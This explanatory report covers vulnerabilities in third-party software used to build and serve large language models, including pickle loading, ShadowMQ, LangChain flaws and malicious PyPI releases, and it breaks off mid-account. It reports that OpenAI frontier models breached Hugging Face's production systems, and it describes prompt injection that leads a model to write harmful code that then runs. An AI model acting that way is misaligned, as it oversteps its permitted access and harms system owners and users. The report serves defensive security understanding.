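# Vulnerabilities in the third-party frameworks and libraries used to build large language models

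## What does LLM software depend on, and how far can one flaw travel?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer other text. What it has learned is stored in a file of numbers called the weights. Ordinary software trains the model, loads the weights, answers requests and connects the answers to a product. Most teams write little of this software themselves and instead install packages that other people publish, mostly free of charge. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Most programs also have transitive dependencies, which are the packages that their dependencies need.

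Building this way saves a lot of work, but a mistake in one package, or an attack on the person who maintains it, can reach people who never chose that package. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, reports that a single bad package can spread risk to thousands of downstream projects (those that build on it).

### The stack, from bottom to top

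The lowest layer of LLM software is a training framework, usually PyTorch, which does the arithmetic of neural networks on graphics processors. Hugging Face's model library, Transformers, is built on PyTorch. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library defines each model once, in PyTorch, and other tools build on that definition instead of writing their own. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that PyTorch would become the library's only foundation and reported that Transformers was being installed more than 3 million times a day, with 1.2 billion installations in all.

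The next layer is the inference server, software that loads a model and answers requests to it. One example is vLLM, which began in a Berkeley laboratory. Its documentation describes it as a library for fast, cheap serving. vLLM is closely tied to the layer below, because it automatically switches to the Transformers version of a model when it has no code of its own for that model (vLLM developers, 2025).

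Higher up, an orchestration framework connects model calls to searches, stored documents and other programs. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives LangChain as its example of a framework for building applications. The top layer is a gateway, which passes an application's requests to the appropriate model provider. According to its *Getting Started* page, LiteLLM offers one interface to more than 100 models, either as a library inside the application or as a separate server that the company runs. Such a gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys to the company's accounts with model providers.

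Not every application uses all five layers. A chatbot that sends questions to a hosted model through LiteLLM doesn't need PyTorch on its own machines. A company that serves its own model needs the bottom three layers and may skip the rest.

### One chain, followed down

A company might build an application that answers questions about video clips and run the model on its own server with vLLM. A developer installs vLLM with pip, the standard Python installer. By default, pip downloads it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anyone can upload packages. It also downloads the packages vLLM depends on, then the packages those depend on, until nothing is missing. These include OpenCV, a library for images and video, which comes with its own copy of FFmpeg, a program that decodes video files. FFmpeg now runs on the company's server, though the developer may never have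 heard of it.

The dependency list determines which versions of OpenCV can be installed, usually by giving a range. NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders*, a set of instructions for its serving software Dynamo, specifies OpenCV 4.13.0.92 or later but below version 5. NVIDIA tested the lower version, and the upper limit stops an installation from silently picking up the next major release before anyone has tried it. Within the range, pip normally installs the newest version it can. A version pin is a line in the project's configuration that fixes one exact version. Pins prevent unexpected version changes, but they also keep an old flaw in place until somebody edits the line.

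In February 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received an entry for a vulnerability in this chain, CVE-2026-22778. (A CVE is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.) An error message from vLLM revealed an address in the server's memory, and FFmpeg's decoder could write past the end of the space reserved for an image. By combining the two flaws, an attacker who sent vLLM a link to a specially made video could run commands on the server, which is known as remote code execution.

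OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. CVSS scores rate severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attack works over a network, how difficult it is and how much damage it does. A default vLLM installation requires no password, which helps explain the score. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers with a video model, so a text-only server with the same vLLM and FFmpeg was not at risk.

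The flaw also reached commercial products that include vLLM. The NVD record lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server, OpenShift AI and Enterprise Linux AI as affected. Red Hat was still adding references to its own security notices at the end of June 2026, almost five months after the record first appeared.

FFmpeg is easy to miss because it arrives as compiled code inside another package, so pip never lists it. Many Python packages bundle compiled libraries this way. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) traced calls from Python code into such libraries and found 39 packages whose Python code could reach a function with a known flaw in a library they shipped. Together, those packages had more than 47 million downloads a month.

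### Honest flaws and malicious releases

The video flaw was an unintentional programming error. Such an error is present in every copy of the affected versions and can go unnoticed for a long time. An earlier analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages, summarized in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found that flaws often went undiscovered for more than three years. The error does no harm until an attacker finds a machine that runs the flawed code and gets hostile input to it.

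A malicious release is a package version to which an attacker has added harmful code. The danger of an accidental flaw depends heavily on how the downstream program uses the package, but that may hardly matter for a malicious release, because the harmful code can run as soon as pip installs the package or a program loads it. Upgrading promptly, the usual advice for accidental flaws, can even install the harmful code. Such code has reached users of both LiteLLM and PyTorch's nightly test builds through pip.

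### An open problem, stated in one paragraph

In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Qiang Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024) list 12 security risks that research had neglected, from mislabeled training data to poisoned user feedback. They worked backward from the user of an LLM application through the app store, the application, the model and the training code to the data, then looked for ways an attacker at an early point could hurt the user. Risks 4 and 5 are vulnerabilities in AI frameworks and in third-party libraries, which the paper covers together in a single paragraph.

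Qiang Hu and colleagues write that researchers do look for vulnerabilities in frameworks and libraries, but mostly study how those flaws affect the software itself and the model. Components further down the supply chain get little attention. The paper gives two examples. Errors in a framework led to serious mispredictions in AI applications on the web, and attackers can alter a framework's functions and hide backdoors in model files to get at users' information. Later, Hu and colleagues call for metrics of one component's influence on another, which they plan to design themselves.

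The paper's discussion of dependencies ends there. It catalogues no CVEs and measures nothing. Its recommendations cover data, model preparation and applications, but none is specific to dependencies. The closest is a call for stronger scanning of the applications that developers upload to stores. The paper is best read as raising a good research question about dependencies.

The gap is probably real, though smaller than one count of the research suggests. Qiang Hu and colleagues reviewed 59 papers, of which 19 dealt with the security of the model alone and 24 only with ChatGPT. In a larger count, *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found 8 papers (2.6%) on the risks of the toolchain and 218 (71.9%) on "artifacts" such as data and models. But they also classed code as an artifact, including the libraries it depends on, so the 2.6% understates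 how much work there was on libraries.

### A first measurement

In their research agenda, Wang and colleagues had similarly asked for ways to follow dependencies over several levels and assess how a vulnerability cascades. Three of the four, Shenao Wang, Yanjie Zhao and Haoyu Wang, then took part in a first attempt, *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Yanzhe Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 54,393 packages from PyPI and npm, its JavaScript equivalent. Using a language model, and human reviewers for the doubtful cases, they narrowed these to 13,486 packages related to LLMs. Gateways were the largest group, with 3,165 packages. In a check of 270 packages, 94.8% had been sorted correctly.

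They then drew a graph in which each package is a point and each dependency a link, 28,704 links in all. On it they placed 180 known vulnerabilities. Of these, 148 came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find bugs in AI software, so the sample leans toward whatever bounty hunters choose to examine. For each vulnerability they counted the packages at every layer of the tree of dependents. (These layers are steps in a dependency tree, and have nothing to do with the five layers of the stack.)

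| Layer | Mean packages affected | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The means overstate how far a typical vulnerability spreads. At layer 2 the mean is 142 packages but the median is 5, so at least half of the vulnerabilities counted there reach five packages or fewer. The mean is pulled up by some very large values, which come from flaws in a few heavily used packages. About 99.3% of the packages have fewer than five direct dependents, but these hubs have far more. The openai library, which is used to call OpenAI's models, has 1,891, the data-table library pandas has 1,864, and Transformers has 1,043. A flaw in a hub can therefore affect a large part of the field, even though a flaw in an ordinary LLM package reaches very few others.

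The pattern reverses at layers 4 and 5, where the median is above the mean and equals the maximum. At least half of the vulnerabilities counted at layer 4 therefore reach exactly 82 packages. Most likely, many of them are in the same hub and share one tree of dependents, which is counted once for each vulnerability. If so, the figures for the deeper layers reflect one or two packages more than LLM software in general.

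### Reach is not the same as exposure

The paper's main example is CVE-2023-6730, a flaw in Transformers disclosed in December 2023. It involves deserialization, the step that turns stored bytes back into program objects. The specific problem is Python's pickle format, which can run code while a file loads. OSV's *GHSA-3863-2447-669p* (2023), which comes from GitHub's advisory, scores the flaw 9.0 ("critical"), while OSV's *CVE-2023-6730* (2023), which comes from NVD, scores it 8.8 ("high"). The scorers disagreed on whether a user must act before the attack works and whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. Both records list version 4.36.0 as the fix.

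Yanzhe Hu and colleagues count 16 packages directly affected by this flaw and 1,336 affected in all, about a tenth of the whole graph. The 16 is puzzling because they also report 1,043 direct dependents for Transformers, and they don't explain the difference. The total of 1,336 matters more, and its meaning depends on the criteria for counting a package as affected.

An unintentional flaw puts a downstream package at risk only if the package installs an affected version and calls the flawed function. The paper is unclear about versions. Its method section describes trees for specific vulnerable versions, but the highest count at layer 2, 1,043, matches the number of direct dependents it gives for Transformers 4.49.0, which was released well after the fix. The 13,486-package graph also keeps only the latest version of each package. Yanzhe Hu and colleagues therefore very likely counted packages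 as affected because they depend on Transformers, whether or not they would install a version with the flaw. They did not check function calls, and they concede in their discussion that the risk becomes real only where downstream code invokes the vulnerable part.

According to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting transformers package* (2023), the flaw in this CVE is in a single function, `RagRetriever.from_pretrained()`, which is part of a system that looks up documents before it answers. A program that uses Transformers to run a chat model has no reason to call that function. So at most 1,336 packages in the graph are exposed, and the true number may be a small fraction of that.

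The paper gives no way to tell how small it is, but research on Python packages in general offers a rough idea. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) analyzed 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 141,044 (about 37%) permit a known-vulnerable version of some dependency, while only 4,655 (a little over 1%) require one. Most of the packages that only permit a vulnerable version will get a non-vulnerable one on a fresh installation, since pip prefers the newest, but an old installation that nobody has updated may still have the vulnerable version.

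There is less evidence on how often dependent projects call the vulnerable code. *PyCG* (2021) introduced a tool that maps which functions in a program call which others. In its case study of a flaw in PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, 42 of the 106 dependent projects that the tool could map called the vulnerable function. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (2023) introduced a later tool, which found call paths to 6 of 36 vulnerabilities in the dependencies of nine projects. Both samples are small, and neither is about LLM software. Such tools can also miss calls that are determined only while a program runs. PyYAML's flaw was in `load`, the function most people install the library for, so the share of projects that call a flawed function in a rarely used part of Transformers is probably far lower than 42 in 106.

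Sometimes an application runs an affected version of a library and calls the flawed code, but is exposed only if another package is also out of date. OSV's *GHSA-69w3-r845-3855* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of Transformers that trains models. The flaw is dangerous only when the underlying PyTorch is older than version 2.6, so two teams with identical copies of Transformers can differ in their exposure.

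These corrections all lower the number, but another would raise it. The graph contains only packages published on PyPI or npm, while much of the software that uses Transformers is private. For example, a company's internal assistant would be vulnerable to CVE-2023-6730 if it still used Transformers 4.35 and loaded document indexes from strangers through the flawed function, but it would not be counted among the 1,336.

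## How do programming errors in these packages let attackers in?

The Transformers flaw CVE-2023-6730 was dangerous because a program treated part of the data it received from outside as instructions. The same mistake occurs in other parts of LLM software, where the data may be a model file that a developer downloads, a message sent to an inference server, or text that the model itself has written.

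### Loading a model file

Python's pickle format stores an object as a short program that rebuilds it when Python loads the file. The program can import and call functions, because complicated objects may need a function call to be rebuilt. Pickle doesn't limit which functions the program can call, so an attacker who writes the file can name one that runs system commands. These commands run during loading, before anyone prompts the model.

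PyTorch's usual model files contain pickles. Its loading function, `torch.load`, has an option called `weights_only` that makes loading them safer. According to mikaylagawarecki's notice to PyTorch users, *BC-Breaking Change*, the loader imports nothing when this option is on and calls only functions on an approved list. The list contains the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. Until version 2.6, users had to turn the option on themselves.

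In April 2025, an advisory credited to the researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that the option could fail. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) lists the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 and gives 2.6.0 as the fix, and OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.3. According to Alexander Lent's comment on Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), a bug report for the Linux distribution Fedora, `torch.load` also accepts an old tar-based file format that PyTorch can only read unsafely, and it loaded these files even with the option on. The fix adds a check that prevents this.

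Before version 2.6, neither setting protected someone who loaded a stranger's file. Careful users were arguably worse off, since the option gave them a reason to open files they might otherwise have refused.

Zhou is also credited with finding a second failure, published in January 2026, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) scores 8.8. This time the loader applied its restrictions but mishandled some of the steps it allows. It ran a step meant for filling in dictionaries on other kinds of objects, and it didn't check that the stated size of the stored numbers matched the data in the file. A specially made file could corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes the problem, according to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24747*.

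In February 2026, the OSV record for this second flaw named the affected package as `pytorch`, but the package people install from PyPI is `torch`. A scanner that matched installed packages against that record alone would have missed the flaw.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face's safetensors format does not use pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and a block of descriptive text, called metadata, and contains no instructions for the loader to run.

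Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit of the safetensors format. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that an attacker could append data to a valid file, so two programs might read it as different models. The developers fixed this, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. PyTorch's security policy, in the copy published as Debian's *SECURITY.md*, calls safetensors the safest format but the most restricted in what it supports.

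Besides a model's weights, software needs instructions for assembling the model, which it usually reads from a configuration file or the metadata. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found three libraries that would run an attacker's code at this stage. Two of them, Uni2TS (from Salesforce) and FlexTok (from Apple and a Swiss university), load weights only from safetensors files.

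All three libraries passed configuration values to Hydra, a library whose `instantiate` function builds an object from a name in the configuration. The developers apparently expected only the names of their own classes. But Hydra accepts the name of any function and calls it with the arguments in the file, so a text file could run an attacker's code, as a malicious pickle does. The error in the third library, NVIDIA's NeMo, seems to date from 2020 or earlier.

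The developers of all three have since restricted which names their code will accept. NVIDIA made the change in NeMo 2.3.2. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. It counted more than 100 libraries behind models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Those libraries could contain the same mistake, though a library can use Hydra safely if it never passes Hydra a configuration from an untrusted source.

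Some model repositories also include Python code. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run it only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. In July 2026 the security company Zafran described ways to bypass this restriction in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generation. According to Zafran's *Facehugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers Open Door to Supply Chain Attacks*, the library fetched a model in two requests and checked for untrusted code only in the first.

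Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that some variants were much harder to exploit than others. One required the attacker to change the repository during the roughly 0.3 seconds between the requests. Another, with a severity score of 8.8, needed no such timing, because the check ignored a file with a particular name that the loader would run. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on May 1, 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers.

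### Messages inside an inference server

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, which pass work to one another. Many inference servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If the receiving socket (the program's connection point) is open to the network and doesn't check who is sending, anyone who can reach it can send a pickle that runs code, without anyone having to download a model.

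In November 2025, Oligo Security reported this pattern in six projects and named it ShadowMQ. Oligo had found the first case in 2024, in Meta's Llama Stack, and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed; the new default engine is unaffected |
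| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Made the server verify messages with a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix as of November 2025 |

Oligo says the mistake spread because developers copied code from one project to another. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file opens with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also says that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. For Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, Oligo shows only that the code was very similar. Their developers could have made the mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is the easy choice and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warned about it.

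Copying still makes flaws harder to trace. SGLang's copied file created no dependency on vLLM, so a package graph like Yanzhe Hu and colleagues' would not connect the two. Fixing the flaw in vLLM would also leave it in SGLang's copy.

The pattern also occurs without ZeroMQ. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines. In version 2.9.1, Ray's client and server exchanged pickles without authentication. An attacker could take over the server, then use it to send malicious pickles to every connected client, including developers' computers.

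The danger of this pattern depends on the setup, and the vLLM flaw is less serious than Oligo's account suggests. Oligo, which sells a product for detecting such attacks, calls the flaw critical and says vLLM fixed it by switching to a new engine. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) says the maintainers decided not to fix it. The flaw affects only the old engine, which was already off by default, and only when a company splits a model across several machines. The maintainers advised anyone with that setup to keep it on a secure network.

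OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) rates the flaw 8.0, or "high". The unsafe code runs on secondary machines that connect to a primary one, so an attacker would have to control or impersonate the primary machine.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of them clearly on working inference servers. The number of vulnerable servers is unknown, because plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ, and an open socket is dangerous in this way only if the program behind it unpickles what it receives.

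### Why the Meta flaw has two scores

Published scores for the Llama Stack flaw range from 6.3 ("medium") to 9.8 ("critical"). GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) shows that the 6.3 came from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, although Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* attributes it to Meta. Oligo also reports two scores from the security company Snyk, 9.3 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale and 9.8 on version 3.1.

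CISA also used version 3.1, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap. CISA assumed that the attacker already has some access to the system and can do only limited damage. A 9.8 usually means that the attacker needs no prior access and can take over the machine. Most of the gap comes from the damage estimate. Under the version 3.1 formula, raising the damage from low to high would bring CISA's score to 8.8, and then removing the need for prior access would bring it to 9.8.

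The higher score is easier to defend on damage, because an attacker who can run code on a server can usually read and change whatever the server program can, and CISA's own entry elsewhere rates the technical impact as "total". It is less clear whether the attacker needs prior access, because Oligo's attack works over a network only if the company's server setup exposes the socket to that network.

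### When the model's output becomes code

Some frameworks have a model write code, which the framework then runs. For example, when a user asks a question about a spreadsheet, the framework might have the model write a short Python program to find the answer. An attacker can therefore use ordinary language to get the model to write harmful code, which then runs on the server. Getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection.

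LangChain had flaws of this kind in 2023. In the first, CVE-2023-29374, generated text reached Python's `exec` function, which runs whatever code it receives. LlamaIndex, another framework for building LLM applications, had the same flaw (CVE-2023-39662). Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who put such a framework behind a website or a Slack bot would expose the server to anyone who could send the site or bot a message. A later LangChain flaw, CVE-2024-8309, let an attacker steer the model into writing database queries that read or changed data without authorization.

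The LangChain flaw disclosed in December 2025, CVE-2025-68664, is less obvious because it doesn't involve asking the model for code. LangChain can save its objects as dictionaries (sets of labeled values) and rebuild them later. It marks a saved object with the label `lc`. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the saving functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape that label (mark it as plain text) when it appeared in ordinary data. When LangChain loaded data containing an attacker's dictionary with that label, it treated the dictionary as one of its own saved objects and built it.

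The attack works only if an application saves data that an attacker can influence and later loads it with LangChain. That data could include a model's reply, if the application saves the reply in a dictionary whose keys the model can set.

The flaw mainly lets an attacker extract secrets. Its 9.3 score reflects a serious loss of confidential information, but little ability to change data and no disruption of service. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core` fix the flaw. The main `langchain` package installs `langchain-core` as a dependency, so checking only the version of `langchain` can give the wrong answer about whether an installation is fixed.

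LangChain's format did not use pickle. Replacing pickle with plain data, as Meta did, helps a great deal, but loading is still dangerous if the data controls which objects the loader builds.

### How typical are these flaws?

Most known vulnerabilities in LLM software are ordinary software flaws. Wang and colleagues collected 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects and classed 431 (81.5%) as traditional. The largest group, with 121, lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Another 91 are injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a web form, for example, and 76 are failures to check what a user is allowed to do.

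They classed the other 98 (18.5%) as specific to LLMs. These include 28 cases of unsafe deserialization while loading a model, 24 of trusting the model's output and 4 of unsafe messages between machines during distributed training. Together, these three groups make up about a tenth of the 529 flaws. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the traditional group also contains some deserialization flaws.

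The sample partly explains these proportions. About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities came from the bug bounty platform huntr. Applications and user interfaces, where web flaws are common, accounted for 210 vulnerabilities, while software for serving models accounted for only 21.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* seems to contradict the 18.5% figure. It examined 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 and found no kind of coding error specific to LLMs. The most common errors were code injection, with 24 cases, and command injection and unsafe deserialization, with 22 each.

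The disagreement is mostly about what to count. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* used CWE, a standard catalogue of coding errors that classifies a flaw by what the programmer got wrong. Wang and colleagues also considered what the attack passes through. Loading a malicious pickle from a model file falls under an old CWE category, "deserialization of untrusted data", but they counted it as specific to LLMs because the pickle arrives in a model. They even included 13 failures to check users' permissions, including one that let a customer edit another organization's prompts.

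The method could reveal a new kind of error only if CWE already had an entry for it, so the CWE result is also less surprising than it sounds. To see what CWE leaves out, the GitHub study also labeled 100 of the advisories using a list of LLM risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Of these, 18 involved prompt injection and 20 involved a model with too much power to act. Developers can therefore find many of these flaws with existing tools for checking code, but they also need to know where a model's output goes.

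### How many running services are exposed?

Wang and colleagues also looked for vulnerable software on the public internet. They took 233 remotely exploitable vulnerabilities in 21 projects and used a search engine for internet-connected machines to find services running those projects. Of 353,211 results, 63,243 responded. The team compared each service's version number with the versions listed as vulnerable and found a match for 28,870, or 45.6% of those that responded.

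Three projects account for 91.6% of the matches: Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine; Open WebUI, a chat interface; and Dify, a tool for building LLM applications. The totals look very different without them.

| Project | Services that responded | Vulnerable version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Dify | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
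| The other 18 projects | 23,190 | 2,430 | 10% |

As with package dependencies, a matching version doesn't prove that an attack would work. The attacker may need an account, for example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can produce both false positives and false negatives. So the 45.6% is best read as the share of services with a known flaw to fix, most of them in three popular products. It also provides little information about PyTorch or Transformers, because these libraries run inside other programs and don't usually answer requests from the internet themselves.

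### Attacks that have happened

Attackers have used at least some of these routes. In the PyTorch notice about `weights_only`, mikaylagawarecki says that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by hiding code in checkpoints (saved copies of a model). The case shows that malicious model files work in practice, but because the intern was an insider, it doesn't show that outsiders often get them past a company's defenses.

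Oligo Security cites ShadowRay, a campaign of attacks on Ray, as an example of what attackers do with hijacked AI servers. The attackers installed software that used the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The attacks are associated with CVE-2023-48022, a vulnerability that Ray's maker disputed.

In July 2026, OpenAI's frontier models breached Hugging Face's production systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 17,000 logged events over a weekend. The models got in through the systems that process datasets. The flaws in Diffusers were in model loading instead, but Zafran sees the same weakness in both: software treats files from a public repository as passive data when they can cause code to run. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models, datasets or software packages.

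## How do attackers get malicious code into trusted packages?

Users install the harmful code themselves when a release is malicious. This happened with PyTorch in 2022 and with LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning in 2026.

Users can protect themselves with a lock file, which pins the exact version of every dependency and records a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) for each file. The installer refuses any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also recommends having the installer ignore new releases for a set period, such as three days, so that researchers have time to find malicious ones.

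Maintainers can also protect their packages by publishing with short-lived credentials, which a thief has to use almost at once, and by signing their releases so that users can check who published them.

### A public package with a private name

PyTorch releases test builds every night for developers who don't want to wait for the next stable version. In December 2022, the Linux builds depended on `torchtriton`, PyTorch's copy of a tool for programming graphics processors. PyTorch kept this package on its own index, a download server separate from PyPI, but hadn't registered the name on PyPI, so an attacker registered it there.

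When someone installed a PyTorch nightly build, pip searched both PyPI and PyTorch's own package index. According to PyTorch (2022), PyPI took precedence, so pip installed the attacker's package instead of the real one. The attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's systems or steal anyone's password. This technique, called dependency confusion, causes an installer to fetch a public package instead of a private or separately hosted one of the same name.

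Pip installed the fake package from December 25 to December 30. The harmful program inside it ran only when a user's code imported `triton`, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran the program. When it ran, it collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys), SSH keys for accessing other machines, and up to 1,000 files smaller than about 100 kilobytes from the user's home folder. It sent this data to the attacker inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that computers make to find websites.

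On PyPI, the attacker described the package as a way to discover dependency confusion. In the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022*, a PyTorch user asked whether this was true and was told not to trust the description. The package collected users' SSH keys, which a real test wouldn't have needed.

Stable releases of PyTorch were unaffected because only the nightly builds depended on `torchtriton`. PyTorch withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency `pytorch-triton` and registered a placeholder package on PyPI so that nobody else could take the new name. NVIDIA also uses placeholders to protect its packages. But each placeholder protects only one name, so maintainers have to remember to register one for every package they host outside PyPI.

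A lock file with hashes would have stopped this attack, because the attacker's file had a different hash, but people who want a new build every night are unlikely to use one. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users only for the first three of the roughly five days that pip was installing the malicious package. Short-lived credentials would have made no difference, because the attacker did not need PyTorch's credentials. Signing would have helped only if pip had required a signature from PyTorch.

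### A publishing token stolen through a security scanner

In March 2026, attackers published malicious code under the real name of LiteLLM, the gateway that holds a company's keys to model providers. LiteLLM's automated builds used a program called Trivy to scan its code for security problems, and attackers had compromised Trivy. According to PyPI, this exposed a token that let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM. Such tokens stay valid for a long time, so a thief can keep using one if the owner doesn't notice the theft.

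The attacker uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on March 24. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests that the attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's official release process. The source code on GitHub remained clean. Both versions searched for SSH keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. Version 1.82.7 hid the malicious code in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file, which can contain code that Python runs every time it starts.

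The LiteLLM compromise was part of a longer campaign by a group called TeamPCP. Datadog Security Labs found that the campaign went through Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm and two security companies, Aqua Security and Checkmarx, before reaching LiteLLM. Three days later it reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use credentials from one compromised package to take over the next. Australian police have since charged two men alleged to be members of the group.

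PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, blocking further downloads. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more reliable because it runs the package index and has published the timing of each step. Before the quarantine, the releases had more than 119,000 downloads, or roughly 780 a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations had no version pin and took the newest release.

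Estimates of the damage are less certain. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, an article on the news site eSecurity Planet, that the releases "may have exposed" credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. The headline states the exposure as fact, but the figure is an estimate of possible exposure, not a count of confirmed thefts.

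Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe in March because the image pinned its dependencies. But a project that didn't list LiteLLM as a dependency could still receive the malware if one of its packages depended on LiteLLM without a pin. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have blocked both malicious versions.

Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped this attack too, since a stolen one would soon have expired. But an attacker who controls a running build may be able to use a fresh credential immediately. PyPI's system for issuing them, Trusted Publishers, can also attach a signed record of the workflow that published a package. The attacker's direct upload would have lacked that record, and users who checked for it might have noticed. LiteLLM adopted the system only after the attack.

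### PyTorch Lightning and an unexplained breach

PyTorch Lightning is a library that organizes the training of PyTorch models. On April 30, 2026, attackers published a malicious version, 2.6.2, and followed it 13 minutes later with 2.6.3. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the harmful code ran as soon as a program imported the package. It started a hidden background process that searched for credentials for GitHub and the main cloud services. It was also designed to use stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other projects, so an infection could spread from one developer to many more users.

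Version 2.6.3 contained the same malware as 2.6.2, with small changes that Sonatype interprets as an attempt to avoid detection.

Sonatype attributes the releases to a compromised publisher account. The maintainers had not confirmed this when they last updated their advisory on May 12, and were still investigating the cause. OSV published the same text at the end of June as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026).

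The maintainers' defenses are hard to judge because the cause is unknown. Short-lived credentials would have stopped someone who had stolen an old PyPI token, but perhaps not someone who had taken over the project's release process. For users, a lock file made before April 30 would have kept the safe version 2.6.1 in place. Waiting three days before installing new releases would also have worked, because the maintainers published their warning on the day of the attack.

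Another defense is to avoid the dependency. On May 11, a separate campaign put malicious code into version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package. The attack didn't affect LiteLLM, which can send requests to Mistral's models but does so directly over the web, without installing Mistral's package.

### How LiteLLM's official pipeline published an attacker's code

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. It moved releases to a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishers, prevented changes to published version tags on Docker Hub and began signing its Docker images, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on PyTorch's Korean forum. On October 21, an attacker got malicious code past all of these measures.

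The attack started with a leaked key. According to LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), a configuration file went into a public GitHub repository by mistake on May 27. It contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM's staff quickly noticed and overwrote the file. They also identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but never revoked the master key.

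The agents proposed code changes on GitHub, so the system held a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full access to every repository, although its permissions could have been narrow. On October 10, the attacker entered the system with the master key and took the token. Two-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the check and doesn't repeat the check for sensitive actions.

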